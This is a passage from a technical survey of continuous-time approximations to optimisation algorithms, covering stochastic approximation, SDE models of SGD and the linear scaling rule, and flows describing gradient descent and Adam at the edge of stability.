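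The limit set of the algorithm consists of the points to which the iterates keep returning. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) relates this set to the flow. If the iterates are bounded, the limit set is connected, the flow maps it onto itself, and any two of its points are linked by a path made of pieces of the flow joined by arbitrarily small jumps. Gradient flow lowers the loss f wherever the gradient is nonzero, so such paths cannot leave a point with nonzero gradient and return to it, provided that the values of f at points with zero gradient do not fill an interval. This condition holds if f is smooth enough, and the limit set then contains only points with zero gradient. If f is strictly convex, the iterates converge to the minimum.

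In the game xy, any circle around the equilibrium can also be a limit set. The theorem allows convergence to a saddle point too, but Robin Pemantle proved in 1990 that noise in every direction rules this out under fairly general conditions.

### Bounded iterates and noise that averages out

On xy with ηₖ = 1/√k, the players spiral off to infinity even though the steps shrink, so boundedness must be proved separately. In 2000, Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn gave a test based on the flow far from the origin. Let g∞(x) be the limit of g(cx)/c as c grows. If the flow dx/dt = g∞(x) has zero as a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, the iterates stay bounded with probability one. For the game xy, g∞ equals g and the solutions circle zero without approaching it, so the test correctly does not guarantee boundedness.

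Their theorem assumed noise that averages to zero whatever happened before. In reinforcement learning, consecutive observations come from a Markov chain, in which the current state affects the next, so the noise is partly predictable. Temporal-difference learning is a typical case. It estimates the value of each state, the expected total of future rewards with later rewards discounted. Suppose that two states A and B alternate, that no rewards ever arrive, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Both true values are zero. The learner has one parameter w and estimates the value of A as w and that of B as 2w. On leaving a state, it moves its estimate towards the discounted estimate for the next one:

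leaving A: w ← w + η(0.9 × 2w − w) = w + 0.8ηw

leaving B: w ← w + 2η(0.9w − 2w) = w − 2.2ηw

Every update on leaving A moves w away from the correct answer, zero. But the average velocity is −0.7w, so the flow dw/dt = −0.7w converges to zero, and so does the algorithm if its steps shrink. A learner that updated only on leaving A would follow dw/dt = 0.8w and diverge. Off-policy learning can diverge in this way because it evaluates one policy using data generated by another.

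*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) extends the Borkar–Meyn theorem to Markovian noise. An earlier extension required stability under the worst possible sequence of observations, which fails here because an endless run of departures from A would make w grow without bound. Liu and colleagues require stability only under the average velocity. For step sizes proportional to 1/k, a law of large numbers for the Markov chain is enough to control the noise.

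The proof that the iterates stay bounded is by contradiction. It splits time into windows of nearly equal length and divides the iterates in each window by their size at its start. If the iterates were unbounded, there would be a sequence of windows in which they grow and along which the rescaled iterates converge to a solution of the far-away flow. But over a long enough window, that flow brings every starting point closer to the origin, so the iterates could not have grown. Since the iterates are bounded, they converge with probability one to a bounded set that the original flow maps onto itself. If the original flow has a globally stable equilibrium, the iterates converge to it.

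The extension covers off-policy algorithms with eligibility traces, which are running records of recently visited states that can grow without bound. The law of large numbers is known to hold for these chains. Steps that shrink more slowly, such as k^(−0.6), require a finer bound on the fluctuations, the law of the iterated logarithm. It is still unknown whether the chains satisfy this law.

The Robbins–Monro conditions don't determine how long convergence takes. The schedule ηₖ = c/k satisfies them for any c > 0, but the elapsed time after k steps is only about c log k. On a parabola with curvature S, the flow's decay factor exp(−St) therefore becomes k^(−cS). If S = 10 and c = 0.1, the initial error falls like 1/k. If c = 0.01, it falls like k^(−0.1), and a tenfold reduction takes ten billion times as many steps.

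### A fixed step and a noise term that depends on it

Neural network training often keeps the step size η constant for long stretches. Reaching time T takes T/η steps, and each adds noise of variance η²σ², so the total variance is about ησ²T. This goes to zero with η, so the limit is again gradient flow without noise, although the fluctuations may matter a great deal at the η used in practice.

To keep them, one can let the equation itself depend on η:

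dX = −∇f(X)dt + √η Σ(X)^(1/2)dW

Here W is Brownian motion, whose increments over separate time intervals are independent and Gaussian, with variance equal to the interval's length. *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (2015) proposed this SDE, and Stephan Mandt and colleagues independently used a version with constant noise in the same year. The factor √η makes the noise in one Euler step of length η match the noise in one step of stochastic gradient descent. The Euler step multiplies an increment of size √η by √η Σ^(1/2), so the added noise has covariance η²Σ. Without the factor, the noise accumulated by time T would be the same for every step size.

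### Matching averages instead of paths

One run of the algorithm draws mini-batches and one run of the SDE draws a Brownian path, and the two sources of randomness have nothing to do with each other. Comparing individual runs is therefore pointless. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, compare distributions instead. The SDE is a weak approximation of order α if, for every test function φ that is smooth enough and grows no faster than a polynomial,

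max over k ≤ T/η of |E φ(xₖ) − E φ(X(kη))| ≤ Cη^α

where E denotes the average over all runs. The test functions x and x², for example, compare means and variances. If the noise is a coin flip, then after one step the algorithm sits at one of two points while the SDE has spread out into a bell curve, yet the two can agree closely on both.

Li, Tai and E prove order 1 for the SDE above. They get order 2 by replacing f in the drift with f + (η/4)‖∇f‖², the modified loss that also describes ordinary gradient descent. The proof replaces the algorithm's steps, one at a time, with the SDE run for time η. Each replacement introduces an error of order η^(α+1), and there are T/η of them. The constant C does not depend on η, but it does depend on T, φ, the number of parameters and the smoothness of the loss, and Li, Tai and E do not try to estimate it tightly. So the theorem cannot be used to decide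 whether η = 0.1 is small enough, and it does not cover what happens when T grows at a fixed η.

Ankirchner and Perko (2024) point out in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent* that plain gradient flow is also a weak approximation of order 1. An SDE with almost any smooth noise term of size √η has the same order, because noise of that size changes averages only by order η. The order is therefore no reason to prefer the SDE, and *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) likewise warns that some SDE models are more realistic than others.

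Ankirchner and Perko instead compute the coefficient of η in each error, for linear regression on fresh data. With one Gaussian feature, one parameter, and the curvature, label noise and initial distance from the optimum all equal to 1, gradient flow predicts the expected loss at T = 0.5 better than either SDE once the batch size exceeds 2.9. The threshold is 8.7 at T = 2 and, by their formula, about 12 million at T = 10. By then the initial error is almost gone, leaving the fluctuation, which gradient flow does not include.

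Surprisingly, for Gaussian features and any batch size above 1, an SDE whose noise is frozen at its level at the optimum approximates SGD better than the SDE with the correct, position-dependent noise, because two errors partly cancel. The SDE's drift contracts slightly more slowly than the discrete steps do, and leaving out the extra noise far from the optimum partly compensates. With heavy-tailed features and small batches, the ranking reverses. Simulations with up to two billion runs per setting agreed with the formulas, but Ankirchner and Perko say that the ranking does not easily carry over to other losses.

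An SDE with constant noise would be a poor choice when a model can fit its data exactly, because it would keep fluctuating where the algorithm comes to rest. In least squares, every mini-batch gradient is a linear combination of the examples' feature vectors, so the noise can move the parameters only within the span of those vectors, and it disappears once all residuals are zero. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) treats this noise structure as a third requirement for an SDE model, in addition to the correct drift and covariance.

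### The noisy parabola

Both models have exact solutions for f(x) = ½Sx² with gradient noise of constant variance σ². The algorithm is xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηS)xₖ − ηξₖ, so its variance v settles where v = (1 − ηS)²v + η²σ². For the SDE, dX = −SX dt + √η σ dW, the variance settles where 2Sv = ησ². Solving for v gives

algorithm: ησ²/(S(2 − ηS)), SDE: ησ²/(2S)

The ratio is 2/(2 − ηS). The table also compares the correlation between successive iterates, which is 1 − ηS for the algorithm and exp(−ηS) for the SDE.

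| ηS | Algorithm's variance relative to the SDE's | Correlation, algorithm | Correlation, SDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1.9 | 20 | −0.9 | 0.15 |
| 2.1 | algorithm diverges | – | 0.12 |

The SDE does not reproduce two behaviors of the discrete algorithm. At ηS = 1, each iterate is a fresh draw of the noise, independent of the previous position. When ηS > 1, the iterates tend to jump across the minimum, as those of gradient descent do on neural networks even without noise.

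The algorithm's variance is larger than the SDE's because a finite step adds the square of its drift to the variance, whereas over an infinitesimal time only the noise contributes. The algorithm's balance can be written as 2Sv = η(σ² + S²v), where S²v is the average squared gradient. If G is that average and N is the variance of the noise, the algorithm's variance is 1 + G/N times the SDE's.

The order-2 SDE is less accurate here than the order-1 SDE. Its correction strengthens the pull towards the minimum but leaves the noise unchanged, so its variance is ησ²/(S(2 + ηS)), which is too small by a factor of 3 at ηS = 1. This does not contradict the theorem, since both SDEs have errors of order η² in this variance. The correction makes the approach to the minimum more accurate, but near the minimum it lowers the variance when it should raise it.

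Li, Tai and E also derive SDEs for momentum. On the parabola, their order-1 equation for the heavy-ball method gives a variance of ησ²/(2S(1 − β)), where β is the momentum coefficient. For small steps, β = 0.9 therefore raises the variance tenfold, as would making the step ten times larger.

### The linear scaling rule

Large batches let many processors share the work of one step, so it is useful to know how to change η when the batch size B changes. Averaging over B independently drawn examples divides the covariance of the noise by B. The noise term in the SDE then depends on η and B only through η/B, and the drift depends on neither. The linear scaling rule therefore multiplies η and B by the same factor r, which leaves the SDE unchanged and lets training reach the same SDE time in 1/r as many steps.

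On the noisy parabola, the rule works only while ηS is small. If ηS starts at 0.1, scaling up by r = 10 multiplies the algorithm's variance by 1.9, and at r = 20 the algorithm no longer settles.

Conversely, Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that the rule can hold where the SDE is wrong. Suppose the loss is flat and the noise does not depend on position. The total movement after a given number of examples is then η/B times the sum of their individual gradients, however we group them into batches, so the rule is exact. But if only one example in a thousand has a nonzero gradient, about 90% of runs have not moved at all after 100 examples, so the distribution of their positions is far from the SDE's bell curve.

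### Testing the SDE on real networks

A direct test has to simulate the SDE, and a conventional simulation computes the full gradient and the noise covariance at every tiny step. Li, Malladi and Arora found a cheaper way, which they call stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG). It takes l steps of size η/l for each original step, and each uses a weighted combination of the losses f₁ and f₂ on two independent mini-batches:

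½(1 + √(2l − 1))f₁ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1))f₂

The weights sum to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares sum to l, so the variance of the noise is l times larger, and l shorter steps add up to the original amount of noise. With l = 1 the method is stochastic gradient descent. As l grows with η held fixed, the method's weak error relative to the SDE shrinks like 1/l. If the accuracy curves barely change with l, the SDE describes the original training run well, at least in terms of accuracy.

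In an experiment with a 32-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, the SVAG curves for l from 1 to 32 closely matched when the batch size B was 128 and the learning rate η was 0.8. When both were eight times larger (B = 1,024 and η = 6.4), SVAG converged to a different curve from that of stochastic gradient descent. As B and η increase together under the scaling rule, the performance of stochastic gradient descent eventually degrades, while the SDE's stays good.

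The breakdown has the same cause as on the parabola. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which can make the output independent of the overall scale of the weights. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weight vector, so each step adds its squared length to that of the weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. Let R be the average squared length of the weights once the two effects balance, and N the average squared length of the noise. For small ηλ,

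algorithm: 2λR = η(G + N), SDE: 2λR = ηN

Li, Malladi and Arora count the two equilibria as close if R, G and N each agree within a factor C. This requires 1 + G/N ≤ C². With C = √2, the value that worked well in their experiments, the noise must be at least as large as the gradient, N ≥ G.

A similar argument limits the scaling rule. Raising η and B by a factor r leaves ηN unchanged but multiplies ηG by r, so the gradient's share eventually dominates. The rule must fail, in the same sense of closeness, once

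r > C²(1 + N/G)

If N is three times G and C² = 2, the limit is r = 8. This forecast is practical because both G and N can be measured in a single run with a small batch. For the classifier above, it put the breakdown at a batch size of 1,024. In tests on three scale-invariant networks, the rule failed close to where the condition predicted. Li, Malladi and Arora count the rule as failing when test error is more than 20% above the best. The argument assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, so it is of little use for the early phase.

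*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) tests a related SDE by simulating it with steps ten times smaller. The simulation qualitatively reproduced the training loss, the test loss and the sparsity of the learned features. This is weaker evidence, because the noise strength was a constant chosen separately in each setting to match the run.

### Is Gaussian noise good enough?

Several researchers have argued that gradient noise has heavy tails, with rare but very large deviations, so a process with jumps would model it better than Brownian motion, which is Gaussian. Li, Malladi and Arora prove that one measurement used to support this claim can misclassify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. They also replaced the mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance and trained on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.8. Test accuracy was 89.3%, against 89.4% with real mini-batches and 75.5%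 without noise. In this setting, the noise seems to affect test accuracy mainly through its covariance.

*Effective Continuous Equations for Adaptive SGD* (Callisti, Romito and Triggiano, 2025) derives SDEs for adaptive methods such as Adam, but lists heavy-tailed noise as a problem for future work.

### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Recent work has mostly applied the SDE. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) reviews what the model reproduces and where it has failed. One success is in describing training on losses with a continuum of minima. Under a suitable model of the noise, stochastic gradient descent reaches the continuum and then drifts towards flatter minima, where the trace of the Hessian is smaller. This drift takes a time of order 1/η, so a guarantee that holds only up to a fixed time T does not cover it.

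*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) uses an SDE for step sizes that change during training. It measures time by the sum of the step sizes so far, as the ODE method does. The drift is then always −∇f, and the step-size schedule affects only the noise, whose variance is proportional to η(t)/B, where η(t) is the step size and B is the batch size. Cutting the step size tenfold should therefore have the same effect as raising the batch size tenfold. Samuel Smith and colleagues had recommended this substitution in 2018.

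The derivation still relies on small steps, so the SDE can be inaccurate when steps are large. On the parabola at ηS = 1, the SDE predicts that a tenfold larger batch and a tenfold smaller step each reduce the variance by a factor of 10. In the algorithm, the larger batch does reduce it by that factor, but the smaller step reduces it by a factor of 19 because it also removes most of the discretisation error.

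## Neural networks trained with large steps

Computing each gradient on the full dataset removes the noise of stochastic gradient descent, but neural network training still departs from gradient flow. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and co-authors found that gradient descent typically raises the sharpness to 2/η, the level at which gradient descent becomes unstable on a parabola. The sharpness then hovers there while the loss keeps falling over the long run, a regime they called the edge of stability. Letting η shrink to zero cannot produce a flow that describes this regime, so researchers have built flows that keep η fixed and average out the oscillation.

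### A vision transformer at η = 0.01

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) follow one training run in detail in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They train a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, to classify a subset of CIFAR-10 with squared-error loss. With η = 0.01, the stability threshold is 200.

The sharpness rose early in training and passed 200 around step 2,900. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The jumps grew, and soon the loss was rising. On a parabola the jumps would have kept growing and the run would have diverged, but here the sharpness quickly dropped below 200 and the jumps shrank. The sharpness then climbed again and the cycle repeated. Around step 3,600 the second-largest eigenvalue also reached 200, and from then on the weights oscillated in two directions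 at once.

The early rise is called progressive sharpening. It is common in neural networks, but no theory explains it, and Cohen and colleagues take it as given.

### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained the sudden drop in 2023 by expanding the loss to third order, one order further than usual. Let w be the weights, S(w) the sharpness and u the top eigenvector. Suppose that the weights are displaced by a distance a along u from a central point w̄. The gradient there is

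∇f(w̄ + au) = ∇f(w̄) + aSu + ½a²∇S(w̄) + …

The term aSu changes sign with a and drives the weights back and forth. The next term contains a², so it points the same way on both sides of the valley. Each step therefore also moves the weights by −½ηa²∇S, which is a gradient descent step on the sharpness. Too much sharpness makes the oscillation grow, and a large oscillation reduces the sharpness, a feedback called self-stabilisation.

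Two parameters are enough to see it. Let f(x, y) = ½yx² − εy with a small ε > 0. The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley, y is the curvature across it, and the loss slopes gently towards larger y. Gradient descent gives

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηyₖ)xₖ, yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + η(ε − ½xₖ²)

While x is small, y rises by about ηε per step. Once y passes 2/η, x alternates in sign and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2ε, y starts to fall, and when y drops below 2/η, x shrinks again. If a cycle returns y and the magnitude of x to their starting values, x² averages 2ε over the cycle and y averages about 2/η.

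### Why the earlier flows fail here

Gradient flow tracked the vision transformer well until about step 2,900 and then took a different path. In the two-parameter example, gradient flow drives x to zero, after which y rises forever. Adding the gradient-norm penalty from backward error analysis does not help, because the penalty is constant along the valley floor. Cohen and colleagues found that this modified flow is slightly more accurate than gradient flow before training reaches the edge of stability, but fails once it does.

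The obstacle is again the sign changes, which no real flow could reproduce on the parabola. The complex-valued flow of Rosca and colleagues does oscillate, but according to Cohen and colleagues it cannot track the long-term path at the edge of stability. Taking smaller steps only avoids the problem. Berthier (2026) points out in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* that the threshold 2/η grows without bound as η goes to zero, so the edge of stability never occurs in that limit.

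### The central flow

Cohen and colleagues model the local time average of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Averaging the expansion above removes the term aSu, because a averages zero. The term with a² remains. If σ² is the average of a², the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −∇f(w) − ½σ²∇S(w)

where one step of gradient descent covers a time η, as before.

To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. By the chain rule,

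dS/dt = −∇S·∇f − ½σ²‖∇S‖²

Progressive sharpening makes the first term positive. Setting the sum to zero gives

σ² = −2∇S·∇f/‖∇S‖²

In the two-parameter example this is 2ε, which agrees with the average over a cycle. The derivation predicts the path of the weights and the size of the oscillation, but it assumes that the sharpness stabilises and does not explain why.

With several eigenvalues at the edge, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ², and the flow becomes

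dw/dt = −∇f(w) − ½∇⟨H(w), Σ⟩

Here H is the Hessian, ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the gradient treats Σ as constant. Three conditions determine Σ:

- No eigenvalue of H may exceed 2/η.
- Σ must be positive semidefinite, as every covariance matrix is.
- Σ may have variance only in directions whose curvature is exactly 2/η.

These are complementarity conditions, meaning that a direction with curvature below 2/η cannot oscillate. They must keep holding as the weights move. If an eigenvalue would otherwise rise past 2/η, its direction oscillates just enough to hold it there. If the eigenvalue would fall without oscillation, the direction stops oscillating. Together these requirements determine a unique Σ at each moment. When every eigenvalue is below 2/η, Σ is zero and the central flow is gradient flow.

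Substituting the formula for σ² back into the flow gives a simpler description:

dw/dt = −(∇f − (∇S·∇f)∇S/‖∇S‖²)

The flow is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When it would otherwise leave this region, it moves along the boundary by removing the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. The same holds when several Hessian eigenvalues equal 2/η.

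Along the central flow, the loss never rises, but it falls no faster than it would under −∇f alone. The measured training loss is higher and less regular because the weights are on the walls of the valley, while the central flow runs along its floor. The curvature in the oscillating directions is 2/η, so the oscillation adds trace(Σ)/η to the average loss. A larger step size η has two separate effects in this description, covering more time per step and confining training to a smaller region.

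### How well it predicts training

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer classified images from a subset of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model learned to sort sequences. They trained each network with squared-error loss and with cross-entropy loss. Gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow, and much closer to it than to gradient flow. In the vision transformer run, Σ also matched the measured variance of the oscillation in each of three directions, even though the oscillation looked erratic.

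The central flow approximates gradient descent less accurately as η grows. At very large η, gradient descent sometimes diverges partway through training, which the central flow never does. Large spikes and strong fourth-order terms also cause errors, more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. The theory relies on third derivatives, so it is poorly suited to networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero.

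Cohen and colleagues describe their derivation as informal and rely on experiments for support. The experiments cover only small networks, because simulating the flow requires repeatedly estimating the top eigenvectors and how their eigenvalues change. They also cover only full-dataset training, and it is not clear that stochastic gradient descent oscillates around any deterministic flow.

### Three time scales

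Berthier looks for a limit in which the central flow becomes exact. The loss is g + εh, where g has a valley of minimisers and the small term εh adds a gentle slope along it. The two-parameter example has this form, with g = ½yx² and h = −y. The step size stays fixed while ε goes to zero.

The motion then has three separate time scales. The oscillation changes sign at every step, a self-stabilisation cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For the two-parameter example with η = 0.3, the numbers are as follows:

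| ε | Sign of x changes | One small self-stabilisation cycle | Rise of y by 1 on the valley floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | every step | about 150 steps | about 330 steps |
| 0.0001 | every step | about 1,500 steps | about 33,000 steps |

Berthier treats the three times as independent variables and expands the path in powers of √ε. The leading term is the central flow. The next term, of size √ε, contains the oscillation and its cycles, so neither appears in the limit as ε goes to zero.

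This is a formal calculation that matches terms order by order. It does not bound the remainder, and Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. It also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η. He notes that this assumption fails in some artificial examples, where the central flow predicts the wrong path.

His own main example adds two terms to the one above. A cubic term in x damps the cycles, as happens in real networks. A small slope in x keeps x from decaying to almost nothing while y is below the threshold. Without that slope, x would take so long to grow back that y would first overshoot 2/η by a wide margin.

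### Rod flow

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so it cannot show the cycles. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) keeps the cycles by treating two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod. It tracks the rod's midpoint w̄ and its extent, the matrix R = δδᵀ, where δ is half the difference between the two iterates. When the weights jump back and forth, δ changes sign at every step but R does not, so R can vary smoothly.

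The changes in w̄ and R from one step to the next follow exactly from the gradient descent update. Replacing those changes with derivatives gives the flow. If g₊ and g₋ are the gradients at w̄ + δ and w̄ − δ,

dw̄/dt = −½(g₊ + g₋), dR/dt = (η/4)(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − (2/η)R

apart from a correction of order η to the first equation, which Regis and Chewi obtain by backward error analysis.

On a parabola with curvature S and the midpoint at the minimum, the second equation becomes dR/dt = (½ηS² − 2/η)R, so the rod grows exactly when S > 2/η. On the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴ with Q > 0, the curvature decreases with distance from zero, and the rod settles at R = (S − 2/η)/Q. This is the squared distance from zero at which gradient descent alternates between two points. The threshold 2/η follows from these equations, whereas it is built into the central flow.

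However, this version of rod flow describes training only after the oscillation has settled into a steady pattern, not during the turbulent period when the sharpness first reaches 2/η.

### Edge flow and Edge Gradient Descent

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, splits the oscillation into a unit vector u and a size a, and gives each its own equation:

dw̄/dt = −½(∇f(w̄ + au) + ∇f(w̄ − au))

du/dt = 2(Hu − (u·Hu)u)

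da/dt = (S(w̄) − 2/η)a

The centre w̄ follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, while the direction turns towards the top eigenvector of the Hessian H at w̄. The size a grows when the sharpness exceeds 2/η and shrinks when it is below. As a grows, the third-order term pushes the centre more strongly towards lower sharpness, so the equations produce self-stabilisation. When a = 0, the equation for the centre is gradient flow.

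To simulate this, Marion applies forward Euler with a time step ρ to the centre and the size. For the direction he uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales it. The result is an algorithm called Edge Gradient Descent:

w̄ₖ₊₁ = w̄ₖ − (ρ/2)(∇f(w̄ₖ + aₖuₖ) + ∇f(w̄ₖ − aₖuₖ))

uₖ₊₁ = Huₖ/‖Huₖ‖

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ(1 + ρ(S − 2/η))

Each iteration needs two gradients and one Hessian–vector product, Huₖ. Automatic differentiation computes Huₖ without forming H, using about as much computation as a gradient. The length ‖Huₖ‖ then estimates S. Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so this works only where that eigenvalue is positive.

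The learning rate η of the modelled training run sets the threshold, while ρ only controls how accurately the computer solves the equations. For example, with η = 0.02 the threshold is 100. Setting ρ = 0.0025 leaves it at 100 and uses eight iterations for each modelled step, whereas running gradient descent itself with a step size of 0.0025 would raise the threshold to 800 and might avoid the edge of stability altogether. One modelled step takes about three times as much computation as a gradient descent step when ρ = η, and about 24 times as much with eight iterations.

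Marion compared edge flow with the central flow on a convolutional network with squared-error loss. Both predicted the training loss well, and they stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent. Only edge flow reproduced the overshoot of the sharpness at the onset and the damped oscillation that follows, because the variable *a* responds with a delay when the sharpness changes.

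In a smaller network, refining the integration from one to eight iterations per step removed most of the loss spike at the onset, and the sharpness still stabilised. Marion concludes that the spike is a discretisation effect, because the growing oscillation makes the centre turn sharply and long steps follow that turn poorly. He suggests shortening the steps around the onset, or adding a little noise along the top eigenvector so that self-stabilisation starts sooner. But gradient descent itself has the spike, and the coarsest integration fits its oscillations best, so solving the model more accurately makes it describe the algorithm less well in this respect.

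### The edge coupling

By mid-2026 there were several flows for the same regime, each with its own derivation. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, a paper from November, derive two of them from one function. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, had introduced this function, the edge coupling, in April:

A(w, w′) = f(w) + f(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

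Setting its gradient with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇f(w), so w′ is the next iterate after w. Setting its gradient with respect to w′ to zero gives w = w′ − η∇f(w′), so the next step returns to w. Both hold only if w is a fixed point of gradient descent or if w and w′ form a cycle of length two. Setting the gradient of the loss f to zero gives only the fixed points.

*The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) works out such a cycle exactly. In the simplest case, the loss is ¼(x² − 1)², with curvature 2 at its minimum x = 1, so the minimum loses stability at η = 1. Beyond that, gradient descent alternates between two points whose sum is √(1 + 3/η) and whose product is 1/η. With η = 1.2, the points are 0.73 and 1.14. The product of the update's slopes at the two points is 9 − 2(1 + η)², so the cycle attracts nearby iterates until η reaches √5 − 1, about 1.24. The midpoint of the cycle, 0.94,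 lies on the flatter side of the minimum, consistent with self-stabilisation.

Regis and Chewi rewrite the edge coupling in terms of the midpoint w̄ and the half-difference δ, and halve it:

Ψ(w̄, δ) = ½(f(w̄ + δ) + f(w̄ − δ)) − ‖δ‖²/η

When the Hessians at the two ends agree, a stable cycle is a minimum of Ψ in w̄ and a maximum in δ. They therefore let w̄ descend and δ ascend:

dw̄/dt = −½(g₊ + g₋), dδ/dt = ½(g₊ − g₋) − (2/η)δ

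This is a new version of rod flow. For small δ along the top eigenvector, the second equation reduces to edge flow's equation for a.

### What was wrong with the first rod flow

The new version corrects an error in the old one. Half the displacement in one gradient step is the sum of a steady part, proportional to the average gradient ½(g₊ + g₋), and an alternating part, proportional to the half-difference ½(g₊ − g₋). The matrix R contains the product of the two parts, which changes sign at every step. The sign change is harmless when one part is much larger than the other. But at the onset of the edge of stability the parts are similar in size, so R does not vary smoothly and the rod stays aligned with the average gradient instead of turning to the sharp direction. The new δ tracks only the alternating part.

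Another adjustment accounts for rounding errors. While the sharpness is below 2/η, δ decays exponentially, and in an exact simulation it becomes so small that self-stabilisation starts far too late. In real training, rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ keep the oscillation from dying out. Regis and Chewi therefore set a minimum size for δ, and Marion does the same for a. The flow then also reproduces when self-stabilisation starts.

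### The central flow as an average of rod flow

To obtain the central flow, Regis and Chewi replace the loss in Ψ with its quadratic approximation around w̄, and δδᵀ with a general covariance matrix Σ:

f(w̄) + ½⟨H(w̄) − (2/η)I, Σ⟩

They then maximise over Σ. If all curvatures are below 2/η, the maximum is at Σ = 0. If any curvature exceeds 2/η, there is no maximum, because more oscillation in that direction always increases the objective. If the largest curvature is exactly 2/η, any Σ confined to the critical directions is a maximiser. These are the complementarity conditions again, and requiring them to hold over time determines Σ uniquely.

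The two flows thus average over different time scales. Rod flow averages only over the sign changes, while the central flow also averages over the self-stabilisation cycles. They are therefore compatible, even though rod flow has a single direction of oscillation at any moment and the central flow can have several. When two eigenvalues are at the edge, the rod keeps swinging between the two corresponding directions.

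Regis and Chewi checked this on a small network by measuring the gap between rod flow's δδᵀ and the central flow's Σ, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means very dissimilar. The gap was 0.69 for a single step and 0.06 after averaging δδᵀ over 250 steps.

| | Central flow | Rod flow (new version) | Edge flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Covariance matrix Σ | Vector δ | Direction u and size a |
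| What sets its size | The limit of 2/η on the sharpness | A differential equation | A differential equation |
| Sharpness at the edge | Exactly 2/η | Fluctuates around 2/η | Fluctuates around 2/η |
| Work per integration step | Top eigenvectors and a complementarity problem | Two gradients | Two gradients and a Hessian–vector product |

### Momentum, RMSProp and Adam

Momentum changes the threshold because heavy-ball iterates that alternate between s and −s on a parabola with curvature S satisfy −s = s − ηSs + 2βs, where β is the momentum coefficient, which gives S = 2(1 + β)/η. *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the edge coupling to methods with momentum by pairing points that include both position and momentum. Regis and Chewi use the extended coupling to derive rod and central flows for heavy-ball momentum, Nesterov momentum, Adam and AdamW.

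RMSProp divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running root mean square of its past values, and Adam adds momentum to this. The relevant curvature is then the preconditioned sharpness, which is the sharpness after the same rescaling. Adam usually multiplies new gradients by 1 − β₁ before adding them to the momentum, which raises the threshold to 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁)), or 38/η for the standard β₁ = 0.9.

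Cohen and colleagues had already derived a central flow for RMSProp, and found that the curvature penalty, which slows the fall in the loss for gradient descent, speeds it up over time for RMSProp. When they switched the penalty off, the flow moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. So RMSProp benefits both from adapting its steps to the curvature and from steering towards regions of low curvature.

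Regis and Chewi tested their flows on gradient descent, RMSProp, heavy-ball momentum, Nesterov momentum, Adam and AdamW. They trained a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss. The flows started from the actual weights 500 or 1,000 steps before the onset and ran well past it.

For gradient descent, both flows stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the iterates than gradient flow did. Rod flow was three to four times closer than the next-best model on the first two networks, but the central flow was slightly closer on the vision transformer. Tracking became less accurate with each additional eigenvalue at the edge. In a longer run, the error rose about tenfold when the second eigenvalue reached the edge and about twofold when the third did.

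For Adam, at the standard settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the new flows were 20 to 30 times closer than the ordinary small-step flow on two of the networks and about six times closer on the convolutional one. The earlier rod flow for Adam had failed at large β₁, and the highest value shown to work was 0.8. Regis and Chewi suspect that it too mixed the steady drift into the oscillation, since the drift makes up more of the momentum as β₁ grows. With AdamW, which also shrinks the weights at each step, both flows again stabilised at the right threshold and were more accurate than the small-step flow.

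### What has been proved

No one has yet proved that any of these flows stays close to gradient descent on a neural network. Regis and Chewi list bounding the gap as future work, and Marion leaves open even a proof that edge flow stabilises itself. The nearest result is by Damian, Nichani and Lee, who proved in 2023 that, under certain conditions and with one eigenvalue at the edge, gradient descent follows a discrete path confined to the stable region.

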